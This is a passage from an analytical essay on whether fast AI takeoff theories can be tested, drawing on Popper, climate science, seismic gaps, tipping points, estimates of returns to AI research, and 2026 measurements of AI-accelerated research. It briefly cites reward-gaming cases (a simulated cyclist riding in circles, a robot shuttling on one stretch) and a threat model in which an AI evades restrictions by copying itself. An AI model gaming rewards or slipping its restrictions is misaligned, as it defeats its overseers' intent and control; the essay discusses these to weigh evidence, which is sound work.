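Another commenter denied that MIRI deserved credit for foreseeing that AI would satisfy its goals in unintended ways. In 1998 researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. In 2004 a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to move forwards and backwards along one straight stretch. Specialists knew about such behaviour before MIRI took up the subject, so seeing it again in language models hardly favours MIRI's theory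 over ordinary machine learning.

Two participants also worked out how to bet on a catastrophe when the winner might not be alive to collect. The sceptic would pay the other person $1,000 immediately. If nothing drastic had happened by the end of 2034, the other person would repay $2,000, increased in line with world share prices. Someone who could invest the money in the same shares, and who thinks it will be worthless after a takeoff, comes out ahead on average if they think a takeoff by the end of 2034 is at least 50 per cent likely. The sceptic wanted double the stake partly because of a guessed 25 per cent risk of never being repaid. In 2026 they put off settling the terms. Such a bet tests when a takeoff happens, not how fast it is, but it shows that someone who makes no early predictions can still risk money on their view.

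### Reasons to give a theory a low prior

In all three disputes, the critics sometimes treated a theory's lack of near-term predictions as a reason in itself to disbelieve it. Popper's work doesn't support this. He held that theories that forbid more are less probable, which follows from the rule that two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. Suppose fast takeoff has a probability of 0.3, and gradual progress beforehand has a probability of 0.6 given a fast takeoff. Adding the prediction of gradual progress then makes the theory easier to refute but lowers its probability to 0.18.

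The rule applies only when one theory is a stronger version of another. Neither fast takeoff nor slow takeoff is a stronger version of the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. If fast takeoff makes no early predictions, that is therefore no Popperian reason to give it a lower prior, and no reason to give it a higher one either.

Popper's own example of an untestable claim illustrates the same point. In a passage reprinted in *Karl Popper summoning demons*, he imagines a theory that some series of Latin couplets, recited properly at the right time and place, will make the Devil appear. The theory uses only empirical terms, but nobody could refute it because nobody could try every series. Popper used it to show why science needs a criterion of testability. But we disbelieve the theory because of what we know about devils and verse, rather than because it is untestable. The claim that some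 combination of chemicals cures a given disease is just as hard to refute, and for many diseases it is quite likely to be true.

Extra assumptions are a better reason for a low prior. In 2024 Barnett summarised MIRI's argument as a series of steps: someone builds an AGI that acts as a single agent, it improves very rapidly, its values have almost nothing to do with ours, and it therefore kills everyone. If each of the first three steps has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before, the probability of all three is 0.51. Another participant replied that Soares considers his case disjunctive, meaning that it doesn't depend on every step in such a list. If there were three independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 0.4, the probability of at least one occurring would be 0.78. A critic would then have more to refute, but could still examine the routes one at a time.

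Only the assumptions about speed matter when judging fast takeoff alone. It requires strong returns to self-improvement, and earlier systems must fall short of transforming the economy. People who doubt that both will hold can reasonably give it a lower prior, regardless of how many predictions its supporters make.

Complexity could also count against a threshold. One way to make this precise is to halve a theory's prior for every extra binary digit needed to write it down. Picking one year out of 32 for a sudden break takes five digits, so a theory that specifies the year starts with 1/32 of the prior. But fast takeoff doesn't specify a year, so it covers all 32 possibilities, and their shares add up to the whole prior. A threshold also need not lower the prior much if it follows from a mechanism. In the equation dy/dt = y^p, explosive and gradual growth differ only in the value of p. The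 penalty should apply to a theory that adds a sudden break to a steady trend without explaining what causes it.

Barnett's best argument was about confidence. Going from his ceiling of 20 per cent to MIRI's 80 per cent takes a Bayes factor of 16, and going from Christiano's 30 per cent for a fast takeoff to 99 per cent takes a factor of 231. If both sides predicted the same run-up, watching it can't have contributed to either increase. The extra confidence must have come from older evidence, such as the growth of hominid brains, or from reasoning alone. So a theory that makes no distinctive early predictions shouldn't fall below its prior credence, but the run-up can't raise its credence either. Someone who began at 30 per cent, and whose theory has made no distinctive prediction since, should still be at about 30 per cent unless they have found a new argument.

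A theory that makes no early predictions can lose credence indirectly, through what this suggests about the person who proposed it. Kokotajlo observed that fortune-tellers and pundits often deliberately avoid any prediction that their audience doesn't already accept. Dramatic theories that make no risky predictions are easy to invent, and most are probably false, so a newcomer to the subject is right to be wary of another one. Kokotajlo thought that MIRI did better in this respect than the average intellectual but worse than some others who worry about AI, and that both he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

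This wariness should fade as someone examines the argument itself, because how a theory came about matters less once they can see its assumptions. Readers who can't judge the argument have to rely on how often theories that went decades with nothing to show have turned out to be true.

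## Theories in other sciences that predicted little for decades

Defenders of fast takeoff often reply that a true theory can go a long time without a successful prediction. In 2024 the AI researcher Vojta Kovarik asked members of an online forum for examples of theories that we now know to be correct but that nobody could have tested in some earlier or imaginary situation. He had noticed that many scientists stop paying attention to a claim once they decide it is unfalsifiable, and he thought they took this too far.

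Kovarik's best example was a group of people who have lived their whole lives in a bunker. They would conclude that things simply fall down and see no reason to accept Newton's stranger idea that all objects attract one another. Someone replied that the group could measure the attraction between heavy weights indoors, as Henry Cavendish did in 1798, and Kovarik agreed that this partly broke the example. Another participant suggested astronomers living 100 billion years from now, when all but the nearest galaxies will have faded from view. They will have no way to find out that billions of others exist.

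The astronomers' case is a good example of a true theory that nobody can test, but they would be right not to believe it on their evidence. Kovarik accepted that distrust of unfalsifiable claims is often a sensible defence against conspiracy theories and wishful thinking, and changed his question to when people wrongly treat unfalsifiability as *evidence* against a claim.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but give a reason why it might stay untestable either way. They ask what a mathematical model would need in order to evaluate the argument for the claim, and compare the problem to a dispute about a rocket pointed straight at the Moon. A sceptic says that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, so a model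 with a stationary Moon cannot settle the dispute, however accurate it is otherwise.

For the extinction claim, Kovarik and colleagues list five conditions:

- The builders of the model have at least tried to make it resemble reality.
- Ideas such as "human" and "harm" are not built into it as simple labels.
- The AI can take apart almost anything in its surroundings.
- Some outcome represents human extinction.
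- The AI has a way around restrictions, for example by copying itself or using other agents.

Each condition makes the model harder to analyse, and a model that met all five might be too complicated to prove anything about. Experiments might require building the dangerous AI.

None of this is very relevant to fast takeoff, because the paper assumes an AI that can optimise without limit and sets aside how or how quickly anyone would get one. It also accepts that researchers might split the problem into parts that simpler models can handle.

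Real scientific theories are a better guide than bunkers, and four questions help compare them. Had anyone tested the mechanism elsewhere? Could supporters say when the theory would become testable? Could they explain why no evidence would appear earlier? Did the theory turn out to be right?

### Greenhouse warming

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation by which the ground loses heat. Physicists had measured this absorption well before 1896, when the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, worked out its effect on climate. He calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the ground by 5 to 6 °C, and that cutting it to two thirds would cool the ground by a little over 3 °C. He also noticed that multiplying the gas by a fixed factor adds a roughly fixed number of degrees.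 In modern notation,

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀),

where C₀ and C are the old and new concentrations and S is the warming from a doubling.

Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. His colleague Arvid Högbom had estimated that the world's yearly coal production, about 500 million tons, would add only a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air, and thought that the weathering of rocks removed about as much. Even if nothing had removed it, ten years of coal would have added 1 per cent, enough by Arrhenius's figures to warm the Earth by about 0.08 °C. His theory therefore implied hardly any warming by 1900, so the lack of visible warming did not have to be explained away.

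The excuse was weaker by 1970, because people were burning far more fuel, yet the Northern Hemisphere had cooled by about 0.5 °C since 1940. Hansen, Johnson and colleagues (1981), in *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, called the missing warming the major difficulty in accepting the theory. They put the carbon dioxide concentration at 293 parts per million in 1880 and 335 in 1980. With Arrhenius's sensitivity of about 5.5 °C per doubling, that increase implies an eventual warming of 1.1 °C, but the world had warmed by only 0.4 °C.

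Hansen and his co-authors used a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, which brings the figure down to 0.5 °C. They calculated that the oceans, which take decades to warm, would have delayed between a fifth and a half of that warming. Volcanic dust accounted for much of the remaining variation.

The physics had passed tests that did not depend on the century's thermometer readings, so it had support even if a critic called these explanations adjustments. Without a greenhouse effect, the earth's average temperature would be 255 kelvin. Infrared radiation escapes to space from an average height of about 6 km, and the air warms by about 5.5 degrees for each kilometre down from there, so the ground should be 33 degrees warmer, at 288 kelvin, which matches the observed figure. The same reasoning gives roughly the right temperatures for Mars and Venus. The model also implied that the eruption of Mount Agung in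 1963 should have cooled the world by 0.1 to 0.2 °C, which is about what happened.

Hansen and his colleagues then worked out when the warming should become visible. Global temperature varied naturally by about 0.1 °C over a decade and 0.2 °C over a century. They expected the warming to exceed one standard deviation of this variation in the 1980s and two in the 1990s. The dates hardly depended on how sensitive the climate was, within the likely range, or on how much fuel people burned, since projected carbon dioxide levels did not diverge much until after 2000. A big volcanic eruption could slow the warming, but they expected a delay of no more than several years unless an unusual number of eruptions coincided.

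This forecast put the theory at real risk. The forecasters estimated that natural variation alone had about a 2 per cent chance of carrying temperature past the second mark. If the greenhouse theory gave that result a probability of 0.9, passing the mark would favour the theory over natural variation by a factor of 45, and falling short would count against it by a factor of about 10. The world did warm. RealClimate (2012), a climate science blog, found that the 1981 projection had underestimated the trend by about 30 per cent but had easily beaten forecasts of no change or of a continued linear trend.

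The theory of greenhouse warming is true, and although thermometers showed little warming for decades, there was always other evidence for it. Similarly, Kovarik excluded it from his own list because simplified models that most people accept can demonstrate it.

### Seismic gaps and the late Parkfield earthquake

The seismic gap hypothesis also began with good physics. Plates of the earth's crust move steadily past one another, but a fault between them can stick. Strain builds until the fault slips in an earthquake and releases it. It seems to follow that a fault is safest just after a large earthquake and most dangerous after a long quiet period. A seismic gap is a section of a fault that has been quiet for a long time and lies between more active sections.

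Testing the seismic gap hypothesis on a single fault could take centuries, because large earthquakes are rare. In 1979 its supporters made a faster test possible by ranking 125 zones around the Pacific at once. More than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above struck the region within ten years, and in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, Kagan and Jackson (1991) rejected the forecast with high confidence. They found that the new earthquakes were disproportionately common in places that had had recent ones, and that places without recent earthquakes had mostly remained quiet.

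Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic Gaps and Earthquakes*, repeated the test with twenty years of records. At most 5 of the 17 zones ranked most dangerous (29 per cent) had had an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, compared with about 48 per cent of the zones ranked lower. If the dangerous zones had been one and a half times as likely as the others to have such an earthquake, the chance of a result this poor would have been about 3 in 10,000. Defenders had objected that the forecast was meant for magnitude 7.5 and above, but using that threshold raised the chance only to 2 per cent.

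A later version of the forecast gave a probability for each zone. Together, these implied that more than 17 zones would have a large earthquake within ten years, but only five did. A rival forecast, in which earthquakes strike at random times at rates estimated from past records, predicted about three. The scores that Rong and colleagues report imply a Bayes factor of at least 60,000 in favour of the rival forecast.

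The most famous forecast was for Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, fitted a line to these dates, leaving out 1934 because it came a decade early. They predicted the next earthquake for the start of 1988, with a 95 per cent margin of 5.2 years either way. Their model allowed for an occasional early earthquake but ruled out a late one. A national council of experts endorsed the forecast, according to CISN, California's earthquake-monitoring network, and scientists covered the area with instruments.

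The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 16 years after the central date. If earthquakes had struck Parkfield at random, once every 22 years on average, the chance of none between 1985 and 1993 would have been about 69 per cent. The forecast put that chance at about 5 per cent, so the quiet years were roughly 14 times as likely if earthquakes were random as they were under the forecast. Jackson and Kagan (2006) add in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the earthquake also differed in character from the predicted one, and that later versions of the model have more adjustable parts and are harder to falsify.

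These failures do not refute the basic physics. Plate motion determines the average slip on faults over a long period, but does not require them to slip at regular intervals. Supporters of the hypothesis had added the assumption of regularity, and that assumption failed. Wyss and Wiemer (1999), in *How Can One Test the Seismic Gap Hypothesis?*, objected that nobody can test the simplified hypothesis worldwide, because faults differ in their history and surroundings. They may be right, but supporters of the hypothesis had themselves made a forecast for the whole Pacific.

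In March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake near Mandalay in Myanmar broke a known seismic gap, a stretch of fault that had been quiet for nearly two centuries, according to KAUST's *When Earth breaks the "rules"*. The rupture continued for about 160 km beyond the gap, according to *Seismic gap breached by the 2025 Mw 7.7 Mandalay (Myanmar) earthquake* (Li, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025).

In July 2025, an earthquake of nearly magnitude 9 off Kamchatka, in eastern Russia, broke almost the same area of the fault as one in 1952. The plates there converge by about 8 cm a year, or about 6 metres in the 73 years between the two earthquakes. But Yagi, Fukahata and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle*, found that the fault slipped more than 9 metres over a broad area in the 2025 earthquake. They infer that the 1952 earthquake had left a good deal of strain unreleased. If so, the time since the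 last earthquake is a poor measure of how much strain a fault holds.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves to a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky. The theory of tipping points is unusual because it describes what should happen before the threshold. In the equation dx/dt = a − x², for example, a system with positive a rests at x = √a, and a small disturbance dies away at the rate 2√a. If outside conditions slowly push a down from 1 to 0.01, the system still returns to rest, but takes ten times as long. At a = 0 it stops recovering, and below that it has no resting state and x falls without limit.

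As the system nears its threshold, it recovers more slowly from small pushes. Even an observer who cannot push it should see its random fluctuations become larger and last longer. The nuclear pile's neutron counts gave a similar warning of criticality.

Biologists have seen these signs in experiments. Dai and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse*, grew yeast whose cells depend on one another to break down sugar, so a population that becomes too sparse dies out. As conditions worsened, the populations fluctuated more and recovered more slowly before they collapsed. Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years. Compared with a neighbouring lake that they left alone, this lake showed warning signs more than a year before its food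 web finished changing.

Some shifts give no such warning. A large enough shock can push a system out of its resting state while the threshold is still far away. *Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur with No Warning* (Hastings and Wysham, 2010) describes a class of ecological models whose irregular behaviour completely hides the approach to the threshold. The climate record is mixed. Dakos and colleagues (2008) reported slowing before eight ancient abrupt climate shifts. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) found no such signs in Greenland ice before the sudden warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably triggered them.

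Of the three cases, this one best supports the idea that a threshold can arrive without warning. But the theory allows for a lack of warning signs only under particular conditions, such as large shocks or irregular dynamics, and researchers can check whether a system meets them. When signs do appear, they show that a threshold is getting closer, but a forecaster also needs to know how fast conditions are changing to estimate when it will arrive.

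### The theories nobody remembers

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found that studying past collapses can mislead researchers. They simulated systems that sometimes collapsed by chance, with no threshold approaching, and examined only those that had collapsed. The usual warning signs appeared too often, because the drift that happened to end in collapse looked like slowing recovery from disturbances.

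Stories about theories that waited decades for evidence can mislead in the same way. Suppose scientists propose 100 theories that predict nothing for a generation, and 10 of them are true. Historians remember 9 of the true theories and 2 of the 90 false ones. A reader of their books would conclude that 82 per cent of such theories were right, when only 10 per cent were. Nobody knows the real numbers, because nobody keeps a list of the theories that failed.

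Kovarik asked for theories "that we now know to be correct", which excludes theories that turned out to be wrong. This was reasonable because he wanted examples to make the idea vivid and planned to argue the case for AI risk directly. A few such examples are enough to refute the claim that unfalsifiable theories must be false, but they can't show how much credence an untested theory deserves.

A theory can keep its reputation after failing publicly. Rong and colleagues counted at least 99 papers since 1995 that mentioned seismic gaps in their abstracts or keywords, and most accepted the hypothesis without addressing the Pacific results. An earthquake in a gap, as at Mandalay, also attracts more news coverage than twelve dangerous zones staying quiet for twenty years.

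### The same questions about fast takeoff

Nobody has tested the mechanism of fast takeoff elsewhere, the way physicists tested the absorption of heat by carbon dioxide. The nuclear pile shows that a smooth change can have an abrupt effect, and the growth of hominid brains suggests that intelligence can bring high returns, but neither involves a mind improving itself. The theory looks more like the seismic gap hypothesis, which added a claim about timing to a sound mechanism. It is hard to doubt that AI will help to improve AI, but it does not follow that the improvement will be sudden, just as it did not follow from the build-up of strain that earthquakes would be regular.

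Supporters of fast takeoff have also not said when the theory could be tested. Christiano's four-year doubling would test it, but perhaps only at the very end. Yudkowsky told Ngo that, under his own model, he should not expect to know what AI would be able to do before AGI.

Fast-takeoff theories do offer an explanation for why AI would have little visible effect on the economy before the threshold. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep even good AI from raising output much, though the rapid spread of chatbots has weakened that explanation. Unlike Högbom's calculation about coal, the explanation doesn't give the size of the effect or show that it would be too small to see. It also doesn't explain why AI's effect on AI research should stay hidden, since a laboratory doesn't need a regulator's permission to use its own models.

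No one yet knows whether fast takeoff is right, so the greenhouse case can't be used as a precedent for believing it. In 1981, Hansen and his co-authors added estimates of how large the greenhouse effect should be in each decade, how much the measurements would vary without it, and when the effect should exceed that variation. Believers in fast takeoff could make similar estimates for the speed of AI research. Critics of MIRI would then have something definite to check, and an uneventful decade would count for or against the theory by an amount that both sides could calculate.

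## Takeoff models with a threshold that can be measured

Some forecasters of a rapid takeoff have begun to publish estimates of this kind, using models whose threshold is a number that researchers can try to measure before anything dramatic happens. Most of these models concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes much more capable by improving AI software, without new chips.

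### Returns to research

Let A stand for the level of AI software, roughly the amount of useful work a company can get out of a fixed set of chips, and R for research effort. A standard economic equation for technological progress is then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ.

The exponent λ describes how progress responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles progress. If λ is smaller, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how fast good ideas run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β) × R^λ, which falls as software improves unless research effort rises enough to compensate.

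As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement speeds up the next one, and if λ is smaller, progress slows down. The ratio λ/β, which modellers write as r, has a critical value of 1, like k in the nuclear pile.

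Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year. With β at 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about 3.3 years. In the equation, an infinite number would take 3.4 years, but real software must eventually approach the best that the chips allow. With β at 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so ten doublings take 1,023 years.

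The run-up to an explosion can be gradual even when r is above 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32 by default, so r is 1.25. Each doubling then takes about 95 per cent as long as the last, and the run-up takes about 18 times as long as the first doubling. If λ were 1 and r were the same, the run-up would take less than eight times as long as the first doubling.

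The simple model assumes that AI does all the research, that hardware stays fixed, that λ and β are constant, and that the automated researchers always have enough computing power for experiments. The last assumption is the most disputed, because AI researchers learn largely by training models and seeing what happens.

### Estimates of r

Modellers can estimate r from the years when people did the research. If research effort grows at a steady rate n, software growth settles at r × n, the rate at which the extra effort just offsets the increasing difficulty. So r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

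Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies this idea to past software. For computer vision, Epoch AI measured progress by the fall in computing power needed to train a program to a given performance, and estimated r at about 1.4. The 1.25 in *GATE* comes from a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and colleagues that covered several kinds of software, including chess programs. *GATE* allows for roughly a tenfold range of uncertainty in β, which is more than enough for r to be either above or below 1.

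Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points out that progress would speed up a lot whatever the value of r, because soon after AI can do all the research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The value of r would determine whether progress then kept speeding up. Davidson started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4, raised it because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, lowered it for other reasons, and ended with a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Spreading the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale gives r about a 58 per cent chance of exceeding 1.

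These figures may be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that they come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, and that some software improvements bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a company a lot if it trains with a lot of computing power and fairly little otherwise. If hardware were fixed, researchers would find fewer such improvements. The estimates also rely on training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar for the kinds of software quality that would matter in an explosion.

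Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point about scale but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone who measured progress across that gap would credit software with gains that depended on hardware. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would make the error much smaller. He asks them to publish the data because outsiders can only guess.

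### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research output is the harmonic mean of labour and computing power, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. With computing power fixed at 1, raising labour from 1 to 10 increases output only from 1 to 1.8, and infinite labour increases it only to 2. An explosion could then last on fixed hardware only if ideas stopped getting harder to find.

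With an elasticity of 1, extra labour always helps, but less than it would if labour were the only input. If labour and computing power have equal weight in research, r must exceed 2 before progress on fixed hardware can accelerate. If labour has a third of the weight, r must exceed 3.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In its baseline version, the two replace each other easily, so fixed hardware need not stop an intelligence explosion. But the conclusion can reverse if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest current models. The sample is small, and the paper acknowledges that its measures of research computing power and wages are limited.

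Changing the weights given to labour and computing power can move r across the threshold, even with the same data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses rough yearly growth rates of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for labour and 1.3 for computing power. If labour had all the weight, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. Giving two thirds of the weight to computing power lowers r to 0.96. Only labour would grow in a software explosion, and it has a third of the weight, so the effective return is a third of 0.96, or about 0.3. More historical data of the same kind won't determine the weights, because labour and computing power grew together. The article therefore proposes experiments, such as giving researchers computing budgets of random size.

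Automated researchers may also find ways around a shortage of computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that they could extrapolate better from small experiments, design experiments that use less computing power, or turn to methods that need fewer experiments. If they did, estimates based on how human researchers use computing power would be too pessimistic.

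### AI 2027 and its grades

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has made the most detailed forecasts. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, and also forecasts the two years before it. For mid-2025 it predicted unreliable AI assistants and a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. For early 2026 it predicted that AI would speed up the leading company's algorithmic progress by 50 per cent.

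Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what happened in its first year. They found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. SWE-bench scores clearly fell short of their prediction, rising more slowly than they expected. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 per cent, which they considered a worse indicator. At 65 per cent of the pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, more data had raised their preliminary estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

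The grade partly depends on the scenario's starting estimate of how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, which the AI Futures Project told readers was too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found in a trial that the tools of that time had slowed experienced developers down. The project argued that the grade might therefore be unfairly harsh, since AI's usefulness did rise a lot during the year. That is reasonable for judging how fast AI's usefulness was changing, but the forecast was still wrong about its level. A reader who had ChatGPT redo the grading in March 2026 got 70 per cent, with a range of 60 to 80.

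A forecast's grade doesn't measure how strongly the outcome favors fast takeoff over rival theories (the Bayes factor), because someone who expected no takeoff at all could also have predicted rising benchmark scores in 2025. But Kokotajlo's forecasts are specific enough for a rival to forecast the same quantities. Yudkowsky did not offer Christiano anything that specific in 2021.

The project also publishes a mathematical model and revises its forecasts every few months. One milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data from METR on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo had also cut the task length required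 for the milestone from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. This cut is a judgement about the forecasting model's own scale, so a critic could fairly give it less weight.

By August the forecasters preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, rather than task length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite task length corresponded to an automated coder. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles, and extend that trend. If the uplift were 1.5 today and that difference doubled every six months, engineers would work at 2, 3 and 5 times their unaided speed after six, twelve and eighteen months. If the uplift instead stayed at 2 for a long time, that would count against the forecast before any takeoff.

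Uplift is hard to measure, though. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found signs that newer tools were speeding up developers, but the trials had become unreliable, partly because the most enthusiastic AI users were less willing to take part.

### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

METR came much closer to measuring the relevant quantity that autumn, when it spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic interviewing staff and examining internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. On an index combining many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)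 reports that alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

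The result surprised people who had made predictions beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this to happen during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. However, METR said that it would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 times. AI's own share of that would be a factor of about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range.

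In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling overall progress requires about ten times as much research labour. Growth in capabilities comes partly from larger training runs, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the whole. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra goes slightly above this range because researchers need more help to keep up the pace as they use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of twelve.

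The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tenfold figure depends on the assumed weights and the other figure is an opinion. Months earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had questioned what exactly Anthropic asked in a similar staff survey and how long people spent answering. But its author also made the kind of commitment critics had asked for, saying in advance that a real fourfold gain would radically shorten his forecasts.

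A trend can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI was contributing little to AI research then. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same time, so the doubling METR found is in addition to that earlier speedup, but another new method could have caused part of it.

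OpenAI's own loss figures also show a break. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text before further training turns it into an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, tested on OpenAI's own code. A logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Few of the models belong to the second period, and the curve alone doesn't show whether AI, larger training runs or better data caused the change.

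Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and considers loss a useful but incomplete measure for doing so. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. This is also a serious gap for estimates of r, because an automated researcher needs those skills.

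Kaplan also gives some support to the idea that better software can improve AI a lot without bigger training runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *AI 2027* had its imaginary leading company training with ten times that many in 2025. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. But a small final training run can follow thousands of experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures therefore don't show that progress would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

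### An initial speed-up and an explosion

Even if METR is right about the doubling and its cause, the doubling is only weak evidence about whether r is above 1. As Eth and Davidson argue, automation speeds up research at first whether or not it is. Suppose automation instantly multiplies research effort by ten, and effort then rises in proportion to A on fixed hardware. The table shows how fast software grows, compared with its rate just before automation, when λ is 1.

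| Software level since automation | Growth rate if r = 0.5 | Growth rate if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 5 times | 14 times |
| 4 | 2.5 times | 20 times |
| 8 | 1.25 times | 28 times |

The first row would not distinguish between the two values. The growth rates differ by a factor of almost three after one doubling of software, and by a factor of eight after two. The difference will be harder to see in practice, because the real transition is gradual and computing power keeps growing. But a company that tracked its software, computing power and AI's share of the work could look for it long before any takeoff was complete.

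Erdil, who helped produce some of the early estimates of r and co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, thinks the evidence for an explosion is still too thin. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together in late November. Erdil gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that the feedback would run for many orders of magnitude within three years, with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. If Erdil started at 15 per cent, evidence with a Bayes factor of six would raise that estimate to about even odds, so a few clear results on r could close most of the gap between the two.

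In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected AGI to take another three decades, but his median for full automation is now 2040. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in the same year.

### Results that would count against each model

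The table lists results that could lower credence in each view before AI goes far beyond human ability. None would refute a view outright.

| View | What it leads people to expect | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
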